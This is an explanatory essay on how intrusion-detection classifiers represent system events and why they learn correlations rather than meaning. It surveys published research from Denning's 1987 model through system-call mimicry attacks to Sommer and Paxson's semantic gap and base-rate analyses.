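# Security classifiers that learn correlations instead of the meaning of events

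## Events, logs and security classifiers

When a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts a machine on the network, the operating system can record that action, called an event, in a log. Almost all events are harmless, but a few belong to an intrusion. An intrusion detection system tries to find those few, either on a single computer, using system calls, log lines and command lines, or in the traffic of a whole network.

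A busy machine produces far more events than anyone can read, so security classifiers do much of the sorting. These programs label events, or groups of events, as malicious or benign, or score how suspicious they are. Some apply rules that people wrote, while many others learn from past data which patterns went with which label. A learned classifier can do well on that data without representing what an event does, what it depends on or what it is for. It may then miss an attacker who changes the pattern but keeps the effect.

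### One event in four forms

Linux's Audit component logs chosen actions. Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, a documentation chapter for administrators, explains one logged event field by field. In this event, an ordinary user tries to use the program `cat` to display the configuration file of the remote-login service SSH. Only the administrator account, root, may read that file. `cat` sends the kernel, the core of the operating system, a request to open the file (a system call), and the kernel denies it.

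The refusal leaves four records in the log, one each for the system call, the working directory, the file and the full command line, all with the same time stamp and serial number. The system-call record alone has 28 fields. Most learning algorithms need something more compact, so engineers convert the records first. The event looks like this in its raw form and after three common conversions:

| Form | The refused attempt to open the file |
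|---|---|
| Raw record (a few fields) | `syscall=2`, `success=no`, `ppid=2686`, `pid=3538`, `uid=1000`, `comm="cat"` |
| Row of features | hour = 14, user is root = 0, call succeeded = 0, file belongs to root = 1, length of command line = 24 |
| Symbol in a sequence | …, 2, … |
| Edge in a graph | process `cat` → OPEN → file `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` |

Even the raw log leaves things out. It contains the event only because an administrator had written a rule to watch that file, and it has no field for why the user wanted the file.

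Converting the event to a row of features drops the file's name, the user's identity and the parent process. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this step as a feature mapping $\varphi$, which turns an object $z$ into a vector of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$, and notes that the mapping is usually not one-to-one. If another user fails to open a different root-owned file at ten to three, with a command that is also 24 characters long, the five numbers are the same, and no classifier working only from them can tell the two events apart.

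The symbol contains even less information. On this machine, 2 is the number of the system call `open`, and a sequence of such numbers shows only which system calls a program made and in what order. A refused attempt to open a protected file and a successful attempt to open a holiday photograph are both recorded as 2.

The edge belongs to a provenance graph, a directed graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose edges are the recorded events between them. *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for investigating attacks, writes an event as a subject, an operation and an object. *No Data?* (2025) uses five items: the type and name of the node at each end, and the type of the edge. These graphs keep names and connections, a large gain over the bare 2, but they lose other information. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), an edge carries only its type and a time stamp, and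 the graph builder merges repeated events of one type between the same two nodes, which removes the number of repetitions. The merging did not reduce the accuracy of that paper's detector.

The outcome of the call can also be lost, sometimes along with the whole event. Zebra, the system in *Enabling Efficient Attack Investigation via Human-in-the-Loop Security Analysis* (2022), filters out failed system calls because they would create false dependencies, since a refused read moves no data. That is sensible for tracing where data went, but Zebra's graph would omit Red Hat's event, and an analyst might well want to know that somebody keeps trying to open a protected file.

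### From events to labels

Misuse detection uses descriptions or examples of known attacks, so it tends to miss attacks that resemble none of them. Anomaly detection uses a profile of normal activity and reports whatever deviates from it. It can catch some of the attacks that misuse detection misses, but it also raises alarms about new but harmless activity.

Either kind can involve training, which means adjusting the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a body of past data. For labeled data the usual recipe, as *UNMASK* (2026) writes it in a study of text classifiers, is

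$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Training is a search for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $N$ examples.

An anomaly detector learns without examples of attacks. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) brought eight detectors for provenance graphs into one code base and identified a common design. The detector trains on benign activity, learning to predict some part of it, such as the type of an edge from the nodes around it. It then makes the same kind of prediction about new activity, and the size of its error is the anomaly score.

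A detector turns a score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. The configuration for Orthrus, one of the eight detectors, sets the threshold to the largest error on the validation data. Other systems use a fixed number or a clustering procedure. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. A toy detector might raise an alarm when it counts more than five refused file openings in a minute. Its boundary lies between five and six, although the sixth refusal is no worse than the fifth.

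A false positive is an alarm about a benign event, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with artificial data in which the class ratio is 1 to 100. The classifier looks excellent on a ROC curve but impractical on a precision-recall curve, which takes into account the share of alarms that are correct. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks and 100,000 benign events, a detector that catches 90 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the benign events raises 5,900 alarms, of which 5,000 are false.

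The amount of activity that a single label covers also matters. According to *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, most leading provenance-based detectors produce alerts that cover tens of thousands of nodes or events. Such an alert can count as a success in an evaluation even though an analyst still has to do most of the work of finding the attack within it.

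### What an event means

Event semantics has three levels that are useful to keep separate: what an event does to the system, what it depends on, and what part it plays in a larger activity and whether it was authorized.

The effect is the change in the machine's state. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, a successful `open` gives the program a file descriptor, a small number it can then use to read or write the file. The refused `open` in Red Hat's example gives the program an error code and, apart from the log, leaves the machine much as it was.

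Dependence concerns the events that made this one possible. The `cat` process had a parent, probably a command shell, and that shell began in some login session. The account's owner may have typed a password, or a stranger may have come in through a flaw in a web server. Provenance graphs exist largely to trace this kind of history. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) distinguishes backward tracking, which finds everything that causally affected a given point, from forward tracking, which finds everything that depends on it. *SPARSE* (2024) adds that an event in isolation doesn't show whether it affected a suspicious event, and finding out requires the whole path between them.

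Dependence still includes many relationships that are rarely of interest. For example, every program that loads a shared library depends on whoever installed the library. *SLEUTH* (2018), an early system for reconstructing attacks, had to eliminate vast amounts of data that met the technical definition of dependence but didn't help explain the attack.

An action's purpose is what it is meant to achieve, and an action is authorized if someone entitled to request it did so. Both are hard to infer from a log. *HOLMES* (2018), which tries to recognize the stages of a long, targeted intrusion in audit data, treats the gap between low-level records and an attacker's goals as a major challenge. The kernel's permission check only determines whether a given account may open a given file, so an intruder with a stolen administrator password passes it.

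The record of a command may not show why someone ran it. PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands on other computers over a network, appears in *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. LOTL stands for "living off the land", which means breaking in with tools that are already on the system. Administrators use PsExec regularly, and state-sponsored intruders have used it too. Both use the same program file, with the same digital signature and the same hash, the fingerprint by which security software recognizes a file. If an intruder with an administrator's password issues a command that the administrator also issues, the two records can be identical apart from time stamps and process numbers, even though one command is maintenance and the other is part of a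 break-in. A classifier that receives only those records must then get one of them wrong.

More context can help. CISA recommends comparing activity with a baseline for the account and combining several logs, so that a login at an odd hour or from an unusual place makes an otherwise ordinary command more suspicious. The agency also complains that security staff often work apart from the IT teams and their routines. This may be the more important point, because the IT team knows whether anyone had planned maintenance for that evening, and the event log may not show this.

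Conversely, events with the same effect can leave different records, even without an intruder. Programs usually make system calls through functions in the C library. Since version 2.26 of the GNU C library, the function `open` has used the system call `openat` instead of `open`. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, the same program can open the same file with the same result, but the log now contains the number 257 instead of 2. If a classifier was trained on sequences of these numbers from before the upgrade, normal activity would now produce patterns that were not in its training data.

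One remedy is to give such variants a common name before classification. *SecLog-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about security logs, merges system calls with similar meaning into a single relation. It also filters out events it rates as weakly causal or noisy, or keeps them only for later queries. Somebody has to make those choices in advance, and a choice that helps detect one attack may discard the evidence of another.

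### What training rewards

Training on past labels rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts those labels, whether or not the feature is part of the attack. This happens because the average penalty falls when predictions improve, regardless of the reason.

Arp and colleagues give the example of a network detector whose training attacks come largely from one region of the network. The detector may learn to recognize a range of IP addresses instead of anything that attacks have in common. Suppose the training data contains 500 attacks and 500 benign connections, and 475 of the attacks and 25 of the benign connections come from one address range. The rule "malicious if from this range" classifies 95 percent of these connections correctly. If the next attackers rent servers elsewhere, the rule catches none of them and still flags the harmless users inside the range.

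*UNMASK* defines a spurious correlation in data by the condition

$$P_{tr}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{tr}(Y=y)$$

The inequality means that knowing the attribute $A$ has the value $a$ changes the probability of the label $y$ in the training data. For the address range, the two sides are 0.95 and 0.5. A genuine mark of the attack would also satisfy the inequality, so deciding which predictive features are spurious takes knowledge from outside the data.

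A classifier that learns the address range often fails to learn the genuine marks as well. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why, though it discusses ordinary classifiers in general, not security ones in particular. Once the easy feature fits most of the examples, the loss on them flattens out and little signal remains to push the parameters toward anything else. In the toy data, that leaves 50 exceptions, which the classifier can memorize. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, make the broader point that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which one the training finds. Anomaly detectors have a similar problem, because a profile of normal activity can include any regularity of the period when it was recorded, even the version of the C library.

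Correlations can still be useful for prediction. The moon drives both the brightness of the night and the range of the tide, so, as Bell and Wang note, a forecaster could predict tides fairly well from moonlight, though neither causes the other. A classifier does not necessarily learn every correlation in its data, and *UNMASK* treats a correlation's presence in the data and a model's reliance on it as separate questions that need separate tests. Whether a correlation is useful also depends on the objective. A list of addresses may be just what a company needs to block this week's campaign, but useless as a general detector of attacks.

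Bell and Wang found four standards in the literature for calling a correlation "spurious": whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. In security, it is most useful to call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the data at hand but has no stable connection with what the classifier is meant to detect. Such features are also commonly called "shortcuts", a term *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) applies to classifiers of encrypted network traffic. Stability is a stricter demand in security than in a field like tide forecasting, because an intruder may change address to evade a detector.

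A semantics-preserving change alters the recorded events but not the effect of the attack. Checking that the effect is the same can be hard, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count two versions as equivalent if they pass every test in a chosen set, though the versions may still differ in ways the tests don't cover. A mimicry attack uses semantics-preserving changes to make its events resemble normal activity. A decision boundary becomes exploitable when such a change moves an attack to the benign side.

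## 1987 to 2009: system-call profiles and mimicry attacks

Anomaly detection assumes that a monitor can find security violations by searching a computer's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out this assumption in 1987 in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her model contains statistical profiles of how subjects (such as users) behave toward objects (such as files), and rules for detecting departures from those profiles. It doesn't depend on any particular type of intrusion.

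The assumption links whether an action is abnormal, which depends on what has happened on that machine before, to whether it is a violation, which depends on what someone was entitled to do. An action can be one without being the other. For example, an intruder with a stolen password who issues an administrator's usual commands commits a violation but does nothing abnormal.

User profiles also had a practical problem. People often change their habits suddenly, so researchers turned to profiling programs instead (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, *Anomalous System Call Detection*, 2006).

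### Windows of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) models its detector on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own material from foreign material. The paper defines "self" as the normal behavior of a program running with root privileges, such as the mail server `sendmail`. Such programs can do more damage than ordinary ones, but they do a limited range of things, which makes them easier to profile than people.

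The detector records the system calls that a program makes in normal runs, keeping their order but discarding their timing and arguments (the values passed with a call, such as the name of the file to open). It slides a short window along this record, one call at a time, and stores every pattern it finds. To check a new run, it slides a window of the same length along that run's calls and counts the patterns it has not stored.

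The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, for example that `mmap` may come two places after `open`. A later version, which Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, describe, stores whole windows and is easier to follow by hand. Here it is with windows of three, and letters in place of system calls:

| Run | Recorded calls | Windows | Result |
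|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A B C D | ABC, BCD | Both stored in the profile |
| Attack | A B D | ABD | Not in the profile: alarm |
| Attack with a C that has no effect | A B C D | ABC, BCD | Both in the profile: no alarm |

The attack needs A, B and D in that order. On their own, they form a window that the program never produced in normal use. If the attacker inserts a C that changes nothing, the attack still works and its record is identical to the normal one. Storing pairs would not help, because the extra C also removes the two unfamiliar pairs in the bare attack (D directly after B, and D two places after A).

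Real programs were regular enough to make the method promising. Forrest and colleagues ran `sendmail` on 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the profile contained only about 1,500 pairs. Other programs were easy to tell apart from `sendmail`. For the file-listing program `ls`, 8.9 percent of the comparisons failed, and for a file-transfer program, 31.5 percent did.

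Attacks on `sendmail` produced weaker signals. One that made the program append a message to a protected file caused 4.1 percent of comparisons to fail. An attack that overflowed a memory buffer scored 1.5 to 4.2 percent, and one that used an old mail alias scored 0.3 percent. An attack on the printing program `lpr`, measured against that program's own profile, scored 1.4 percent. Normal mail scored zero, so all four attacks were visible. But the detector measures how unfamiliar a run is, which is a poor guide to danger. When two accounts forwarded mail to each other in an endless loop, a configuration mistake with no attacker involved, the score was 1.8 percent, six times that of the alias attack.

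Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss intruders who used another person's account and attacks that exploited race conditions. In a race-condition attack, the attacker seizes a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, so the program may make only its usual system calls. They recognized that the calls' arguments might also matter, but wanted to see how well the simple definition would work without them.

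### Semantic no-ops

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, generalized the trick in the last row of the table. They called a system call a "no-op" if it has no effect, or none that matters to the attacker. Some calls are always no-ops, such as requesting the process's own ID and ignoring the result. Most others become no-ops when called with an invalid argument, because the kernel refuses the request but the detector records the call as though it had succeeded.

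This works because every detector Wagner and Soto knew of ignored the return value, the kernel's report of whether a call succeeded. They concluded that nearly every system call can serve as a no-op. They listed six exceptions on Linux and expected four of them to cause an attacker little trouble. The other two end the process or put it to sleep.

They then turned the search for an undetected attack into a problem about formal languages, which are sets of sequences over some alphabet. The alphabet $\Sigma$ is the set of system calls, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all sequences of them. Let $A \subseteq \Sigma^*$ be the sequences that raise no alarm, and $M \subseteq \Sigma^*$ the sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when

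$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset$$

If the attack needs the calls $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and $N$ is the set of calls that can serve as no-ops, then $M$ contains every sequence of the form

$$N^* M_1 N^* M_2 N^* \cdots N^* M_n N^*$$

where $N^*$ stands for any number of no-ops, including none. In the toy example, $N$ contains only C, so $M$ contains A, B and D in that order with any number of Cs before, between and after them. The detector accepts three sequences of three or more calls: ABC, BCD and ABCD. Only ABCD belongs to both sets.

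Both sets are regular languages, meaning that a machine with a finite number of states can recognize each one. For a detector with a window of six, the machine only has to store the last five calls. A program can run the two machines side by side and search in polynomial time for a sequence that both accept. The search took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments.

### The experiment on pH

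Wagner and Soto tested pH, a descendant of the 1996 detector. pH also slows suspicious programs, doubling the delay with each recent mismatch. It was the only such system whose source code they could obtain. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server handling hundreds of large downloads, then chose a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the unmodified attack.

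The first search found nothing because the attack used three system calls that no sequence allowed by the profile could reach, so padding could not hide it. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack by hand. Instead of opening an interactive session with root's privileges, the new version added an administrator account to the password file, which did not require those three calls. This time the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. A detector that stored whole windows, which is stricter than pH, found no mismatches in the sequence.

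The experiment covered one attack, one server program, one operating system and one detector. Wagner and Soto never built the padded sequence into a working attack or ran it against a protected machine, and they did not measure how well an outsider could guess the profile. They also assumed the attacker could take over the program without making any revealing system calls. They considered this reasonable because overflowing a buffer does not itself make a system call.

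The hand-made change matters as much as the padding. The two versions of the attack have different immediate effects and share only a purpose, which is to give an intruder control of the machine. The profile ruled out every padded form of the original attack that the search considered. It failed because the attacker could reach the same goal in another way, and a list of familiar call sequences contains no information about goals.

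### Longer windows and secret positions

A simple way to restrict padding is to use a longer window, because the attacker must then imitate longer stretches of normal behavior. The cost is more false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured it on records from a name server, a program that translates the names of computers into addresses, with 21 days for training and 12 for testing:

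| Window | False alarms per day, stored pairs | False alarms per day, whole windows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534.08 |

Storing pairs produces far fewer false alarms because it accepts combinations that never occurred in training. With a window of six, the stored pairs allowed about 9.4 million sequences, while storing whole windows allowed 958. An attacker can also search through the extra sequences.

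Inoue and Somayaji also tried keeping part of the detector secret. Their "random schema masks" use a long window but compare only a random selection of its positions. Comparing eight of 20 positions instead of all 20 cut false alarms from 307 a day to about four. An attacker who doesn't know which positions are compared has to make the whole window look normal or risk repeated failures. The masked detector found about as many anomalies in one recorded attack as the whole-window detector did, but the experiment did not include an attacker trying to defeat the mask. No mask can expose an attack whose calls reproduce a complete normal run, as the padded attack in the toy example does.

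### Where a call comes from

Other researchers also recorded where in the program each call was made. Sekar and colleagues recorded the program counter, the memory address of the instruction that made the call. Feng and colleagues also recorded the call stack, which shows the functions waiting for another function to finish and the return address where each will resume.

Suppose two functions in a program both make the system call C. The program always makes call D after the first function and call E after the second. A detector that records only C would accept E after the first function, although the program could never do this. Recording the call stack distinguishes the two cases and removes this "impossible path", which an attacker might otherwise use.

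Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared such profiles on four file-transfer and web servers. They took an attack that adds an administrator account and searched exhaustively for the shortest padded version that would pass. On one version of the Apache web server, the shortest version that passed a profile using return addresses and one previous step made 28 calls. With two previous steps, no padded version passed. Reading the return addresses slowed a large compilation job by less than 6 percent, so they recommended always checking them. But they assumed adequate training data and did not measure false alarms, and richer profiles usually need more training to keep false alarms down.

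Return addresses can also be forged, because they are stored in the program's own memory, which the attacker may control after a break-in. Gao and colleagues forged them in a small demonstration program and defeated an implementation written by the inventors of the call-stack method. The forged addresses take up space, which can rule out an attack if the vulnerable buffer is small. They also proposed randomizing the locations of functions in memory so that an attacker would not know which addresses to forge, but noted that malicious code already running inside the program could search its memory for the addresses.

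Forging this information by hand takes skill, but Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues automated much of the work in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (2005). Their method makes each system call from its proper place in the program, then regains control by altering stored addresses that determine what the program does next. A tool analyzes the program's machine code to find suitable places and calculate the changes needed. They used it to exploit three vulnerable programs without setting off advanced system-call monitors, and analyzed three real applications to check that the technique applied more widely. The attacker still has to find a sequence of calls that the monitor accepts, as in earlier mimicry attacks.

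In *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) replied with a defense that analyzes the program's control-flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can follow which. It addresses how an attacker regains control between system calls, but does not examine what the calls do to the machine.

### What a call is given

System-call arguments seem closer to meaning, since opening a shared library and opening a password file are very different acts. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) describes a detector that learns what the arguments normally look like for each system call a program uses. Mutz and colleagues developed the approach further in 2006.

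One of its models uses only the length of text arguments such as file names. From training data it estimates the mean length $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. When a new argument has length $l > \mu$, the model gives it the score

$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, whatever its distribution. A low score is suspicious. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 120 characters scores 25/10,000, or 0.0025. Names no longer than the mean all score 1. The score helps detect attacks that insert long strings into a program.

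The names `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/shadow` both have 11 characters, so the length model gives them the same score. On a typical Linux machine, any user may read the first file, while the second contains the protected versions of users' passwords. A second model looks at how often characters repeat, ignoring which characters they are, and it would find only a small difference between the names. Mutz and colleagues combine several models partly because any one of them may miss an attack, so this example doesn't show that their whole system would miss the substitution. It does show that a model can examine arguments and still measure only their surface features.

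Argument models made padding harder. According to Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, the 2003 detector caught Wagner and Soto's padded attack because calls designed to fail often have very odd arguments. But some no-ops, such as the request for a process's own ID, have no arguments. Mutz and colleagues assume that an attack's arguments differ substantially from normal ones, and they acknowledge that an attack whose arguments look normal will escape.

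Later systems combined several kinds of evidence. In *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis*, Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero (2008) grouped calls with similar arguments and added a Markov model of how likely one kind of call is to follow another. Disguising only the arguments or only the order of calls is then less likely to work, but an attack that is normal in both respects can still pass.

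### Specifications and program code

A monitor can also start from a written specification of what a program may do, instead of learning from examples. Forrest and colleagues contrasted their work with that of Ko, Fink and Levitt, who used a formal language to specify the system calls and arguments allowed to each privileged program. A specification might allow a mail server to write only to users' mailboxes. This is closer to the meaning of events than any profile of sequences, because the person who writes the specification knows what the program is for.

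That person also has to write a specification for every program and revise it when the program or its configuration changes. Other researchers therefore derived the rules automatically from a program's code. The early monitors could be very slow. Mutz and colleagues report that one by Wagner and Dean needed more than an hour to process a single `sendmail` transaction. A later system by Giffin and colleagues worked without the source code and was usually fast enough.

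A monitor built from code accepts every path that the code allows, even one that no training run ever took. Inoue and Somayaji used sets to compare the two approaches in their 2006 paper. If $\text{safe}$ is the set of harmless program states and $S$ is the set a monitor accepts, then

$$\text{missed attacks} = S \setminus \text{safe} \qquad\qquad \text{false alarms} = \text{safe} \setminus S$$

For a learned profile, $S$ omits legitimate behavior that did not occur in training, which causes false alarms. A monitor built from the program's code raises almost no false alarms, because legitimate runs follow that code. But when both monitors use the same features, the code-based monitor accepts everything the learned one does and more, so it misses at least as many attacks.

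The 1996 attack made `sendmail` append a message to a protected file. `sendmail` could not work out where to deliver the message, so it wrote it to a file for undeliverable mail, as its programmers intended. The attacker had replaced that file with a link to the protected one. A monitor built from the code would find nothing wrong, since every step was part of the program, but the learned profile produced more mismatches because `sendmail` rarely took that path. A written specification could also miss the attack if it compared only file names, because the system call used the permitted name.

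Inoue and Somayaji concluded that researchers had paid too much attention to mimicry. They thought that false alarms and the need for training kept anomaly detectors out of everyday use, and that monitors built to resist mimicry had lost the ability to catch other attacks. Of the successful attacks in the 1996 experiments, they thought mimicry could reasonably have disguised only the buffer overflow. Somayaji had helped to build the original detector, and their argument relies on analysis and published results instead of new tests. Still, the `sendmail` example supports them on one point, which is that rarity is sometimes the only clue. Rarity is still only correlated with attacks, since an administrator may also have a good reason to use a neglected feature.

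### The "semantic" method and the ADFA data

Creech and Hu (2014) later described a well-known detector in *A Semantic Approach to Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. It combined contiguous patterns, in which the system calls are adjacent, with discontiguous ones, which can have gaps. They wanted the combination to reflect the activities a programmer writes in a high-level language, which the kernel receives only as a stream of calls. They also created the ADFA Linux data set, with a modern operating system and contemporary attacks, because much of the field still relied on data from the 1990s. They reported excellent results on the old and new data and claimed that the method was inherently resilient to mimicry.

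Patterns with gaps have an advantage over fixed windows because simple padding doesn't remove them. The pattern "A, then B, then D, with anything between them" matches the bare attack ABD and still matches after the attacker inserts a C. A classifier might learn that this combination is suspicious.

In the toy example, though, the normal run ABCD contains the same pattern. Once the attack is padded, the two sequences are identical, so no method that uses only the order of calls, with or without gaps, can distinguish them. This method can still resist mimicry when the attacker's imitation is incomplete.

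Changing an event's effect and its record separately shows whether these features carry meaning. If call C fails in one run and succeeds in another, the effect changes but the sequence does not. If the C library uses `openat` in place of `open`, the sequence changes but the effect stays the same. Features with meaning should change only in the first case, but patterns of system-call numbers change only in the second. Creech and Hu's features capture longer and more flexible patterns than a window of six, which may well improve detection, but they still describe only the order of calls.

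### Cost and effect

For their search, Wagner and Soto needed different kinds of knowledge to describe $M$ and $A$. To describe $M$, they had to know what system calls do, including which ones change nothing when they fail and which can replace one another. For $A$, they only needed to know which calls had followed which in training. Later defenders also checked addresses, arguments and program structure, which made $A$ smaller, sometimes too small to contain any padded version of a particular attack. Attackers then had to do more work, but some of it only once, because a tool like that of Kruegel and colleagues can be reused on other programs.

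Wagner and Soto advised designers to record which calls fail and with what error, an easy step toward representing the effects of calls. This would expose much of the padding made from deliberately failed calls, but not a successful call whose result the attacker ignores. To recognize that call as padding, a detector would have to determine that nothing later in the attack depended on its result. Provenance graphs record some of these dependences, but researchers eventually built mimicry attacks against detectors trained on them as well.

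## 2010: the semantic gap between anomalies and attacks

By 2010, researchers had applied almost every kind of machine learning to network traffic, from neural networks to clustering, but hardly any organization used the resulting detectors. Organizations usually used Snort, which compares traffic with written descriptions of known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why machine learning had succeeded in translation, text recognition and product recommendations but not in network anomaly detection, which relies on Denning's assumption that attacks look different from normal use. They argued that finding attacks is a different kind of task from the others, with several difficulties that make one another worse.

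### Training on normal traffic alone

Machine learning is better at finding things that are alike than at finding things that don't belong. Sommer and Paxson give the example of Amazon's recommendations, which are based on which products the same customers tend to buy. An anomaly detector for the same data would look for products that people do not buy together. Many pairs of products have no customers in common, so it would report a vast number of meaningless pairs.

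A detector meant for new attacks also has no examples of them to train on. If a classifier has examples of both web browsing and password guessing, it only needs to find a difference that separates them. If it has examples of browsing alone, it needs an accurate model of every form browsing can take, because it will treat anything else as suspicious. This approach relies on the closed-world assumption that the examples cover one class completely and everything else belongs to the other. Sommer and Paxson accepted that it can work well if the model is very precise or mistakes do little harm.

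Precision is hard to achieve because normal traffic varies so much. The paper's conference talk included a well-known measurement of office network traffic from 1989, with packets counted in intervals from a hundredth of a second to 100 seconds. The traffic looks about equally bursty at every scale, even though one would expect longer intervals to average out the bursts. A sudden burst is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Traffic is steadier over days or weeks, so a detector can use long-term totals instead, but a brief attack may barely change them.

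### What a deviation means

A detector can reliably report traffic that differs from its profile and still be useless to the operator, who has to find out whether that traffic is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this missing step the semantic gap. They complained that many studies left it out and tested only whether a detector could find deviations.

Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on whose network it is. They describe an organization that tolerates peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users' computers exchange files directly, as long as nobody shares inappropriate material and the volume stays modest. To report violations of this policy, a detector would need to know what that organization considers inappropriate and how much sharing is too much. An alarm for every use of file sharing would help little unless the organization banned it outright. In their experience, vague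 policies like this were common.

They then claim more generally that any choice of features fundamentally limits what a detector can determine. Many network detectors use flow records, which list the addresses, times and amounts of data for each connection but not its content. It is hard to see how anyone could recognize inappropriate material from those records. Recording the content would remove that obstacle, but the detector would still lack the organization's standard of what is appropriate, which isn't in the traffic.

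Their other example is the theft of personal data. Some kinds are easy to describe. US social security numbers and bank account numbers follow fixed formats, and a person who knows the format can write an accurate rule for detecting them in a few minutes. An anomaly detector built without those descriptions is unlikely to notice such data. They thought a learning algorithm would have difficulty working out an accurate rule even from examples of traffic with and without the data.

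Smith, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, a paper about malicious software, connect the same limit to a standard formula. Let the label be $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is the set of features and $\varepsilon$ is variation that the features cannot explain, with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of a trained model $\hat f$ at a point $x$ is then

$$\text{Err}(x) = \big(E[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + E\Big[\big(\hat f(x) - E[\hat f(x)]\big)^2\Big] + \sigma^2$$

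The first term, the squared bias, measures how far the average trained model is from the truth. The second term, the variance, measures how much the model changes with the training sample. Better algorithms and more data can reduce both, but not the last term, the irreducible error $\sigma^2$. If the features lack the information needed to answer the question, the resulting mistakes are part of $\sigma^2$.

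If 1,000 uploads have identical flow records and 30 of them contain stolen customer data, a classifier that uses only flow records must treat all 1,000 alike. It can label them benign and miss 30 thefts, or label them malicious and raise 970 false alarms. At best, it can give each upload a 3 percent chance of being a theft, and another million flow records would only make that estimate more precise.

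### The cost of errors

Errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation or text recognition. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage, whereas a poor book recommendation matters little and a reader can usually correct a misread letter from its context. Sommer and Paxson thought the field's lack of success was mainly due to this low tolerance for errors, combined with conditions that produce more of them.

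They relied here on Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. If $I$ is an intrusion and $A$ an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

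Imagine a network with 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1 percent of its alarms are real. At five minutes an alarm, checking them would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Perfect detection would add one correct alarm and change the share very little. Only the false-positive rate makes much difference:

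| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 50% |

Axelsson reached a similar figure for a much smaller site, with a million audit records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real if the detector catches everything, and 58 percent are real if it catches 70 percent. At one in 1,000, the share of real alarms falls to about 2 percent, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond. He based these numbers on plausible assumptions because measurements of real intrusions were scarce.

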